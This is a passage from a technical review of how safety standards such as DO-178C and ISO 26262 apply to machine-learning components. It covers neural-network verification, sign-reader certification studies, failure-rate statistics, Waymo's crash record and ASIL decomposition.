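Full neuron coverage also leaves most of the network's behaviour untested. In a layer of 100 neurons that can each be on or off, 100 or fewer well-chosen images could activate every neuron at least once. But the layer has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of activity, about 10³⁰, and the network's answer depends on the pattern. Measures based on combinations of neurons are more demanding, but engineers would still need to know how high a score justifies Level C or Level A.

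In a later study, *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel list neuron coverage as a possible way to fill the gap at the higher levels, but say that its dependability and its relation to each level need further analysis. Until that analysis exists, engineers can use neuron coverage to look for more varied tests, but an assessor has little reason to accept it in place of structural coverage.

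### How a prover checks a network

A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody would think to test. Engineers specify the range and a condition the output must satisfy. A program called a prover, or verifier, then tries to show that the condition always holds or to find an input that violates it.

Suppose a tiny network takes a number *x* between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A prover that bounds each neuron separately gets a range of 0 to 1 for both, so it can prove only that the output is at most 2.

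The prover then splits the range at zero. The neuron that computes max(0, *x*) always gives 0 when *x* is negative, and the other neuron always gives 0 when *x* is positive. The output is therefore at most 1 in both halves, which proves the property. Leading provers also combine limits with splitting, but their limits are much tighter. Each neuron that needs splitting can still double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce about a million.

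Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. The 2025 competition had seven ranked tools and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets containing 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows some of the 2026 networks, several of which the organisers carried over from earlier years.

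| Task | Learned parameters | Input values | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions between aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Restrictions on the advice over a whole region of inputs |
| Classifying small images with a transformer, a more complex type of network | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after tiny changes to the image |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Estimate stays stable, moves in the right direction, or remains within a set range |
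| Recognising traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Same label after small changes to the image |
| Classifying photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | About 150,000 | Same label after small changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

Competitors attempted to verify networks of these sizes, but a prover can run out of time on any of them. The time limits for the 18 VGG16 problems average 20 minutes. The transformer problems use unusually shallow and narrow networks because transformers are hard to verify.

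Even so, some earlier descriptions of formal verifiers are out of date. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) described them as slow and limited to small networks of a simple type. The leading tools now accept transformers and many other designs, and have been tried on some very large networks.

### What the proofs establish

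Many of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image close enough to a particular one. In the transformer problems, each colour value may change by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. A proof covers an enormous number of almost identical images, but not the next photograph from the camera, even if it shows the same street.

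Proving that a network is stable around an image also does not show that the network is accurate. The two transformers in the competition correctly classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images, so they would often be wrong even if a prover showed that they were stable around many images.

Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, argue that certification would require global robustness, which covers every possible input. They also point out that engineers often can't express the property they want mathematically, such as good performance in any weather. This is the same lack of a complete rule for recognition that made requirements difficult to write, and faster provers don't solve it.

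To verify a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera, one group of researchers attached a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, all with known ranges, so a prover can check its steering over a whole region of positions and headings. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a wet taxiway with the sun reflecting off it.

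Formal proof works best when a network has a few inputs with a physical meaning and engineers know what the output should be. ACAS Xu and the aircraft-component networks are good examples. For the component networks, engineers can require the estimated life to stay within a certain range when the sensor readings stay within theirs. The small altitude-recommending network from Collins Aerospace, which replaces a known calculation, should also suit this approach. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues cite an industry report with a similar conclusion in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. According to that report, proof is possible for networks of limited complexity with restricted inputs and outputs, if engineers can express the conditions mathematically, but matching the confidence of DO-178C by testing alone is infeasible for a complex network.

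An assessor must also check that the proof applies to the installed program. Many provers produce proofs about exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues explain that an input very close to the limit can therefore satisfy a property on one computer and violate it on another. For 2026, they tightened the rules for checking violations that tools report, but acknowledged that the underlying problem remains.

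Provers can contain mistakes too, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer but awards only 10 for a correct one. An AI coding assistant wrote most of Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. Its answers may still be correct, but a developer who wanted to replace a DO-178C verification activity with a prover would have to show that the prover itself is reliable.

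The conclusive evidence that Sifakis demands is therefore achievable for some properties of some learned components, but nobody can yet show conclusively that a pedestrian detector detects pedestrians, which is its most important property.

### An airport-sign reader at Level D

The most detailed attempts to apply DO-178C to a neural network come from a group at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center. The group describes three versions of a hypothetical system that uses a camera to read the signs beside runways and taxiways. The first reads signs aloud to the pilots, who can still see them. A failure would have a minor effect, so the group assigned it Level D. The second warns the crew about a "do not enter" sign and brakes if they don't respond, which makes it Level C. The third guides an aircraft that taxis by itself and would need Level B or A.

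The group's 2021 analysis explains why Level D is feasible. It treats the trained network as the low-level requirements from which programmers write the code, since the network specifies exactly which calculations to perform. No Level D objective concerns low-level requirements, so the difficulty of tracing individual weights does not arise. Level D also does not require structural coverage. Only nine of the 43 verification objectives in DO-178C apply at this level.

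One of those nine objectives applies to parameter files, which DO-178C treats as a separate category because they change a program's behaviour without changing its code. A file of weights seems to fit this category, so the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from it, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network. They therefore propose not to treat the weights as a parameter file, and exclude the objective. This is consistent with their decision to treat the network as a design from which programmers write code. But a certification authority could disagree, and their claim that a network can meet every applicable objective depends on this choice.

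For the follow-up study, the group built the Level D version. Its network finds signs in images of 128 by 128 pixels and distinguishes red instruction signs from yellow information signs. Conventional software then reads the text. The table groups the 11 development and verification objectives the study considered.

| What Level D requires | What the group did |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements that are accurate, consistent and traceable to the system's requirements | Treated the written requirements and the training images together as high-level requirements, and had colleagues review them |
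| A safety assessment of requirements that the developers added | Considered them when choosing the level, but did no formal assessment |
| A software architecture | Considered this unnecessary for a single network |
| A program that runs on the aircraft's computer | Left this out as conventional work |
| Correct behaviour in normal and abnormal conditions | Tested the network on a desktop computer |
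| Tests for every high-level requirement | Sorted the test images into folders labelled by requirement, and had colleagues check them |

The group found no public collection of airport-sign images, so it generated 500 images with a flight simulator, using four American airports in different weather and at different times of day. It set aside 30% of them for testing. It also took about 50 real images from online videos filmed in cockpits. The abnormal tests included poor light, poor visibility, and objects that carried text but weren't signs.

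The network had to detect at least 95% of the signs, a threshold the group chose arbitrarily. It detected more than 99% across the real and simulated test images combined. The study calls this measure precision, but calculates it as the share of the signs present that the network finds, which most researchers call recall. A false detection on the ordinary test images would therefore not lower the score, although the abnormal tests did check for some false detections.

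The real images provide much less evidence than that percentage suggests. Even if the network had found every sign in 50 independent images, the formula for drivers in takeover tests would show only that it finds at least about 94% of such signs, at 95% confidence. Several frames from one video provide less evidence than the same number of independent images.

The network also missed the target on its first tests. The group examined the failures, corrected faulty labels, added training images for the difficult conditions, and repeated this until the network passed. This is a sensible way to develop a network, but a test set that guides development no longer measures performance independently. Gariel and colleagues recommend a separate certification set that the developers never use, preferably one collected by an independent party.

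Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet all the necessary Level D objectives. Their study supports this for the objectives they carried out, if an authority accepts their treatment of the weights. The result is largely due to how little Level D requires. The developer tests the software against its requirements but doesn't have to explain what happens inside it, which is reasonable when pilots can read the sign themselves.

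### Two networks at Level C

At Level C, the objectives on low-level requirements and statement coverage apply, so a single network is no longer enough. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues therefore run two different networks side by side in *Runway Sign Classifier*. Aviation practice allows engineers to develop two sufficiently independent components to Level D when together they perform a Level C function.

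| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes likely locations and then classifies them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |

Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements also specify different computer hardware. A conventional program compares the networks' results. If both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place, the program passes on the first network's result. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid.

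To compare locations, the program divides the area where the two predicted boxes overlap by the total area they cover. The result is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. The group set the minimum at 0.32, which is lenient, because two equal boxes still score 0.33 when one is shifted sideways by half its width.

The group chose this limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and didn't report how many errors it would let through. The figures behind the limit include a mean overlap score of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. One of these must be wrong, because scores between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 0.47.

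The study examined 23 objectives beyond those it had covered at Level D. It counts 14 as met directly and four as met by testing the network itself instead of the final program on the aircraft's computer. It describes the remaining five as justified by the use of two networks, but its own analysis supports this for only four:

- identifying low-level requirements that don't come from a higher one
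- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- testing every low-level requirement
- executing every statement in a meaningful way

The fifth concerns how components exchange data and control. The group says conventional methods could satisfy it, but left that work out of the study.

Those four objectives help engineers find behaviour that nobody intended. Comparing two networks is a reasonable substitute only if the networks seldom make the same mistake, and the study doesn't measure how often they do. Using different designs and training images should make shared mistakes less likely. But both networks learned from simulated scenes and follow the same description of the airports, weather and distances to expect. If that description omits something important, both may fail together.

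The comparison is also better at blocking wrong answers than at preventing missed signs. If each network misses 5% of signs and their misses are independent, both miss the same sign in only 0.25% of cases, but at least one misses it in 9.75%, and the system then gives no valid warning. The system can alert the crew that its output is invalid when only one network misses the sign, but not when both do, because their outputs match.

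This design therefore suits the automatic brake, which could cause harm by responding to a sign that isn't there. It is less convincing for a warning that the crew has come to rely on.

### What remains at Levels A and B

The group has left the self-taxiing version for future work, and pairing two networks won't be enough to make it certifiable. ARP4754A, the recommended practice for developing aircraft systems, lets two independent components share a Level B function if each meets Level C, or a Level A function if each meets Level B. The networks would then have to meet the traceability and coverage objectives that didn't apply to them at Level D.

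Level B also requires tests of every decision outcome, and Level A requires MC/DC. A network can pass both almost automatically, for the same reason that statement coverage is uninformative. The developer could record these objectives as met but would have learned almost nothing about unintended behaviour, which has far more serious consequences at these levels. For example, a self-taxiing aircraft that misreads a sign could enter an active runway with no pilot to notice.

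Besides neuron coverage, Dmitriev and colleagues suggest generating large numbers of simulated taxiing scenarios and focusing on those likely to cause failures. They also suggest recording each neuron's normal range and raising an alarm in flight if an input pushes a neuron outside its range. They say both ideas need further evaluation. Formal proof could help verify particular properties of the sign reader, but nobody has a mathematical description of every image that contains a sign.

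The Level C study compares its objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance on machine learning and finds no counterpart there to the four objectives it justified by using two networks. EASA was apparently prepared to look for other kinds of evidence, such as about the data and the learning process.

### Whether any authority approved these systems

None of these studies reports an approval. The sign reader is hypothetical and isn't part of an aircraft project, and the group's work didn't cover dealing with a certification authority. NASA hosts two of the papers and employs one of the researchers through a contractor, but it doesn't certify civil aircraft. The same three researchers wrote the 2021 analysis and the Level D study, so the analysis isn't an independent check on the group's conclusions.

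Gariel and colleagues at Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, also did not certify a model in their NASA-funded work. They trained a network to detect other aircraft in camera images, using 724 images for training and 379 for testing. It achieved an average precision of 79%, a score that reflects both missed aircraft and false detections, and performed worse at longer distances. They state that the network is "not meant to be certified itself" and use it to show how a developer could track the data, code and settings behind a model.

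Durand and colleagues, also at Xwing and at Stanford University, go further and propose that authorities judge the performance of the whole system without looking inside the network. They argue that network designs are too numerous and change too quickly for authorities to certify each one. This approach avoids the difficulties with traceability and coverage, but the developer must then show by statistics alone that the network fails rarely enough. In their example, a system that detects runways may fail at most once in 10,000 approaches.

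## Showing that failures are rare enough

Testing alone can show that a system meets a limit like the one in the Xwing engineers' example, one failure in 10,000 approaches. This would take about 30,000 representative approaches without a failure, for 95% confidence. Engineers set far lower limits for the most dangerous failures, and no practical amount of testing can show that a new system meets them. Sifakis holds that ISO 26262 and DO-178B nevertheless require "conclusive trustworthiness evidence" from a rigorous design method. If he is right, a learned component supported only by test results fails at this step, however good those results are.

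### Proof, statistics and process

Evidence that software is safe enough can come from a mathematical proof, statistics on how the software performs, or records of how its developers built it.

A proof comes closest to being conclusive because it covers every input in a stated range. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that people and tools make mistakes in proofs, and that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no problem yet qualified. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it.

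In a statistical demonstration, engineers run the software in realistic conditions, count the failures, and calculate how high the true failure rate could be. They don't need to look inside the software, so the method works equally well for a trained model and a hand-written program. The result applies only to the version they tested and to conditions like those in the test.

Process evidence is indirect. An assessor who accepts it assumes that careful development usually produces software with few dangerous faults.

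### What the standards ask of software

DO-178C relies on process evidence and on tests against requirements. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Holloway point out that none of the standard's objectives directly measures the software's effect on safety, or even its correctness. The objectives concern things an assessor can check, such as whether engineers reviewed the requirements and whether the tests achieved the specified coverage. The standard's stated aim is "an acceptable level of confidence", which is well short of conclusive evidence.

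DO-178B also doesn't assign failure rates to software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes its statement that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Level A, the level for software whose failure could be catastrophic, therefore doesn't mean one failure per billion hours. That figure comes from the aircraft's safety analysis, which limits how often a catastrophic failure condition may occur. Engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of physical parts, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement excludes software faults.

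A limit of one failure per billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure of a given critical system. An airliner has many critical systems, so a much looser limit would mean regular crashes.

ISO 26262 makes a similar division, setting numerical limits only for random hardware failures. It also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Graydon and Holloway complain that the standard's aim of providing "guidance to help avoid" the risks of faulty electronics is too vague for anyone to test whether the standard achieves it.

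IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 descends, makes more use of statistics for software. It recommends statistical testing, and an advisory annex lists how much failure-free operation would support each of the standard's grades. For a continuously running system at the highest grade, the annex gives 3 billion hours at 95% confidence.

Neither ISO 26262 nor DO-178C requires proof that software is safe or a demonstration of its failure rate. Sifakis's claim that they call for a rigorous design method is better supported. A learned component lacks the detailed requirements and readable code that much of the process evidence depends on, but conventional software doesn't meet a conclusive standard of safety either.

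### Three billion hours

The figure in the IEC annex follows from a short calculation. Suppose software fails at random moments, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

*P* = e^(−*rT*)

After a test without failures, engineers can reject any rate that would have made such a result less than 5% likely. Setting *P* to 0.05 gives

*T* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

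The table applies this to limits from both industries, although the ASIL limits officially cover only hardware. The last row assumes an average speed of 30 mph and uses NHTSA's rate of one death per 74 million miles on American roads, as cited in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024).

| Limit | Rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one copy running continuously |
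|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |
| Dangerous hardware failures at ASIL D | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| Dangerous hardware failures at ASIL B or C | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Road deaths with human drivers | 1 in 2.5 million | 7.4 million | 840 years |

Testing many copies at once shortens the test. A thousand computers would still need about 340 years to accumulate 3 billion hours, but a thousand cars could reach the figure in the last row in less than a year of continuous driving. Large car fleets can therefore gather useful statistics about deaths, while no comparable test is possible for the airliner limit.

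The burden is even greater than this, because software that only just meets the limit has a 95% chance of failing during the test. To have roughly a three-in-four chance of passing, its failure rate must be a tenth of the limit. If one failure occurs and the engineers don't change the software, they need about 4.7 / *r* hours in total instead of 3 / *r*. If they fix the fault, they have a new version and, strictly, have to start the test again.

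### Debugging, faster tests and past success

Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the airliner limit in the table. At that rate, even 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

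Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from debugging, where engineers find and correct faults one at a time, measure how the failure rate falls, and project the trend. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

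Faster testing helps only when a system receives inputs rarely. If a program acts once a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they can reach the target in 1.3 years. A flight-control computer acts at least ten times a second, so the same test would take over a million years. Testing a camera-based network in a car would also take too long, unless engineers can run it much faster than real time on images that represent real driving.

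Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking how much a good record should change someone's mind. They show that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should expect an even chance of another 1,000. The chance of lasting a billion hours is about one in a million. A short test can leave someone confident in an extremely low failure rate only if they were nearly that confident beforehand.

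Littlewood and Strigini found that evidence about the development process justifies only modest amounts of such confidence. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in each of *n* projects. With no other information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product is not reliable enough. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody has confirmed the earlier successes. Confirming them is hard for the reasons already given.

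Combining a good process with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, though in their view not nearly enough. They also reported that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers seldom find such faults, but together these faults can still cause failures across a large fleet.

Daniels and Tudor object to the statistical method. A counter that overflows may work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run, so the danger can't be inferred from its past successes. A program that mishandles 29 February could run for 35,040 hours without failing and then stop the next day. They also doubt that a million copies running for an hour each are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, because some faults appear only after long use.

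These objections make long tests less reassuring but don't reduce the amount of testing required. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption of a constant failure probability may hold for simple software that stores nothing between runs. A frozen network that examines one image at a time also stores nothing between runs, so the method suits it better than many ordinary programs. But the network's failure rate still depends on which images it receives, and the software that tracks objects from one image to the next does store information.

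### From wrong frames to dangerous failures

Developers usually report a network's errors per image, which makes the network seem much more reliable than it is. A network that misreads one frame in 10,000 is 99.99% accurate, but a camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so the network makes 3.6 errors an hour. At the same frame rate, Butler and Finelli's aircraft target allows about three failures in a million billion frames.

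Most vehicles don't act on a single frame. Suppose the car responds wrongly only when the network makes the same mistake in three consecutive frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of this in any three frames is one in 10¹², and the car would respond wrongly about once in 28 million hours.

But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so a network that misreads one will often misread the next. If errors come in runs of ten frames, the network's 3.6 errors an hour form one run every 2.8 hours, and every run is long enough to pass the three-frame check. Under these assumptions, the car responds wrongly ten million times as often as it would if errors were independent.

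*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports both kinds of error in laboratory tests of an automated golf cart on rollers. The software sometimes classified an object at a fixed, safe distance as too close and sent a braking command. A single such error could halt the cart, because once it began braking it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. The team proposed braking only after several braking commands in a row.

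That remedy would not have corrected the cart's other mistake. When the team placed a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart, the network in many cases classified the whole panel as a bed, probably because of the blank space around the car. No check that only counts frames would catch a persistent error like this.

Many errors are also harmless. The network may miss a pedestrian who is walking away from the road, or the radar may detect the person anyway. If a run of errors occurs every 2.8 hours, but only one run in 1,000 causes the car to miss someone in its path, a dangerous run occurs every 2,800 hours, which is still far too often.

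Shahbeigi and colleagues set a limit of one failure per 100 million hours for lane detection, which allows only one run in 36 million to be dangerous. To justify that fraction by counting, engineers would need about 108 million runs without a dangerous one. Collecting them would take 300 million hours, exactly as long as measuring the dangerous failures directly. Engineers can shorten the work only by using other knowledge, such as how often pedestrians cross the car's path and how reliably the radar detects them.

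### Hundreds of millions of miles

Developers of driverless cars can avoid these conversions by counting crashes, which already reflect how errors combine and which ones matter. *Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how much driving this takes. At the time, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company needed to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. That would take a hundred cars more than twelve years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

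Showing that self-driving cars are slightly safer than human drivers takes much longer, because it requires measuring a small difference between two low rates. Bloomfield and colleagues quote Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". This argument applies to evidence gathered before release. A company with thousands of cars already on the road can accumulate the miles, but the public bears the risk meanwhile.

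Sifakis agrees that test driving would take exorbitant time and money, and worries that business pressure will lead the authorities to accept self-certified systems without conclusive evidence. SciLogs' *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics* reports that, in a 2019 lecture, he criticised manufacturers who conclude that a car is safe because it has driven a hundred million miles without an accident.

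The arithmetic supports him on deaths, because a hundred million miles without one shows only that the rate is below one per 33 million miles, a limit more than twice the American average. But he asks too much for crashes in general. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, so they would have had about 400 in a hundred million miles. A fleet with none would almost certainly crash less often than people do.

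Simulation can add test miles cheaply, and Sifakis favours it if engineers make the simulator realistic and use it to explore rare and dangerous situations. In the golf-cart project, the team saw three problems in the laboratory that it did not see in the fully virtual tests: a low detection rate for cars, the cart's inability to accelerate after a braking command, and a blind spot near the camera. The virtual tests were also not repeatable because timing varied between runs, so engineers could not be sure that a changed result came from a change in the software. A billion simulated miles can support a claim about the failure rate on real roads only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause failures, including those its designers have not thought of.

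### Waymo's record

The strongest evidence from real roads comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its cars carry passengers without a driver, and it publishes how far they travel, which other companies don't have to do.

Waymo's researchers have compared its vehicles with human drivers several times. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The later one divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a separate study of insurance claims. The company's latest figures run to the end of June 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

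The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

| Evidence | Driverless miles | Comparison | Result per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human crash rates from earlier research | 80% fewer injury crashes; 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
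| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims adjusted for where the cars drove | 92% fewer injury claims; 88% fewer property-damage claims |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 222 billion human miles in the same areas and years | 81% fewer injury crashes; 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Human drivers | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

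*Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) gives the IIHS rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Over 50 million miles, the Waymo rate corresponds to about 64 crashes. If random variation in that count were the only source of error, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 60% to 76%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the overall result, but the interval does not account for errors in the comparison.

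Some of those errors could be large. Waymo has to report any physical contact to the federal government, while ordinary drivers often don't report minor collisions, so the IIHS researchers had to judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. They chose 22% of the 736 crashes that companies had reported for automated vehicles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Including more incidents would have raised Waymo's rate.

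Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit below 25 mph, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so the difference in severity may partly reflect where the cars drove. A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, even though its laser and radar sensors don't need daylight.

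Other critics question the human benchmark because it includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars without automatic braking. Koopman and Widen write that a new car's automatic braking might prevent so many crashes that the car looks safer than the average vehicle, even if its self-driving software drives worse than a person would in the same car.

The insurance study partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than all drivers, so better equipment alone seems unlikely to explain the result. Nobody has made an equally good comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

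*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the proportions of different crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it can include every company that reports to the federal government. Its findings agree in direction with the reductions that Kusano and colleagues reported, but its method does not measure how often cars crash. Koopman, quoted in Infobae, warns that company dashboards of overall results can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures.

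None of this yet shows whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the American average of one death per 74 million miles, people would cause between three and four deaths in 271 million miles. If nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car in that distance, the company could claim with 95% confidence that its death rate was below one per 90 million miles. With one death, that upper limit would rise to one per 57 million miles, which is worse than the human average, and with two it would rise to one per 43 million.

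In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo could hardly have prevented the crash, but if researchers exclude such crashes for Waymo, they must also exclude them for human drivers. They also need to compare Waymo's death rate with the human rate on the same streets. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, which is more than enough to reverse a close comparison.

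Waymo's 95% reduction is for deaths and serious injuries combined. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so including them gives a clearer statistical result. The figure is good evidence that the cars reduce severe harm overall, but to infer a lower death rate from it, researchers have to assume that deaths fall when serious injuries do.

The formula's assumption that failures are independent could be wrong because every car in a fleet runs the same software, whereas human drivers seldom all make the same mistake at once. Koopman and Widen mention a defective update that causes a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it, or a power cut that disables traffic signals across a city. A fleet could drive safely for hundreds of millions of miles and then have many serious crashes in one afternoon.

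Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers on the same streets. This evidence doesn't apply to another company's software, and it applies to a trained component in Waymo's cars only as part of that system.

### Whether following a standard makes software safer

Sifakis prefers the aerospace approach, in which developers establish safety through design, to one that relies on miles driven. But Graydon and Holloway found "little compelling evidence" that standards for safety-critical software work, and no agreement on what working would mean. Their findings give a reason to doubt that the aerospace approach is as well supported as he suggests.

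Participants at a 2014 workshop proposed several definitions of what it means for a standard to work. A standard might limit the uncertainty about whether software is safe, prevent particular mistakes, or make developers more competent. It might also work by giving certifiers the power to refuse bad products. Researchers would need different data to test each of these, and companies keep much of that data confidential. Several participants believed that the best teams would build safe software without any standard.

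Defenders of DO-178B usually cite aviation's safety record. Daniels and Tudor report that nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software developed to DO-178B that failed to implement its requirements correctly. They consider this record, built over nearly 30 years in a fleet that had grown to about 27,000 commercial jets, sufficient evidence that the standard works.

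That claim excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong, as on the Boeing 737 MAX. Daniels and Tudor also cite an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust because a requirement allowed them only when both main landing-gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. They conclude that requirements are the main weakness, and recommend formal methods to improve them. Tudor works for a company that sells a formal-methods tool, and the paper includes a favourable trial of the tool.

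If 27,000 jets each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need 37 years to accumulate 3 billion hours, and different aircraft run different software. Their record can therefore support the claim that DO-178B usually leads to reliable programs, but it can't show that any one program fails only once per billion hours.

Graydon and Holloway also object that the record doesn't show what caused the good results. Careful developers may both follow the standard and write safe software, so some of the safety may come from their care rather than from the standard. Pilots, maintenance and cautious aircraft design also contribute to safety. Graydon and Holloway add that a standard might work less well for more complex software or greater autonomy than it did for older systems, which makes the aviation record particularly weak support for learned components.

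The prescribed activities are still useful despite this criticism, because reviews and tests find real faults, even if nobody has measured how much safer the finished product becomes. But the criticism means that an assessor can't reject a learned component merely because its developer lacks conclusive evidence, since the developer of a conventional Level A program lacks it too.

An assessor of conventional software can still draw on decades of similar products and on code that people can read and trace to requirements. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, this evidence justifies somewhat more confidence before testing begins. A machine-learning pedestrian detector has a shorter history and gives reviewers less to examine, so its developer needs stronger evidence from testing, but no test is long enough to provide it for the lowest failure rates.

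## Limiting the learned component with monitors and redundancy

When developers can't show that a learned component fails rarely enough, they often try to make safety depend on it less. They leave the component at a low safety level and make conventional parts responsible for safety, since they can specify, trace and verify those parts in the usual way. This works if the conventional parts can prevent harm without relying on the learned component's output.

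### Splitting an ASIL between two parts

Because requirements inherit the ASIL of their safety goal, a detector that serves an ASIL D goal must normally meet ASIL D. Engineers can avoid this through ASIL decomposition. As Schildbach explains, they may lower the ASILs of two parts that are sufficiently independent and redundant, meaning that either can satisfy the original requirement alone. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards* (2020) found no other way to lower a learned component's ASIL after the hazard analysis.

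The table shows the permitted splits for the two highest levels, as the software vendor No Magic lists them. The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the original requirement.

| Original ASIL | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) and A(D), B(D) and B(D), or D(D) and QM(D) |
| C | B(C) and A(C), or C(C) and QM(C) |

In a B(D) and B(D) split, engineers develop two independent parts to ASIL B, but they must still integrate them and analyse their independence to ASIL D. In a D(D) and QM(D) split, one part must meet the full safety requirement, and the other needs only ordinary quality management.

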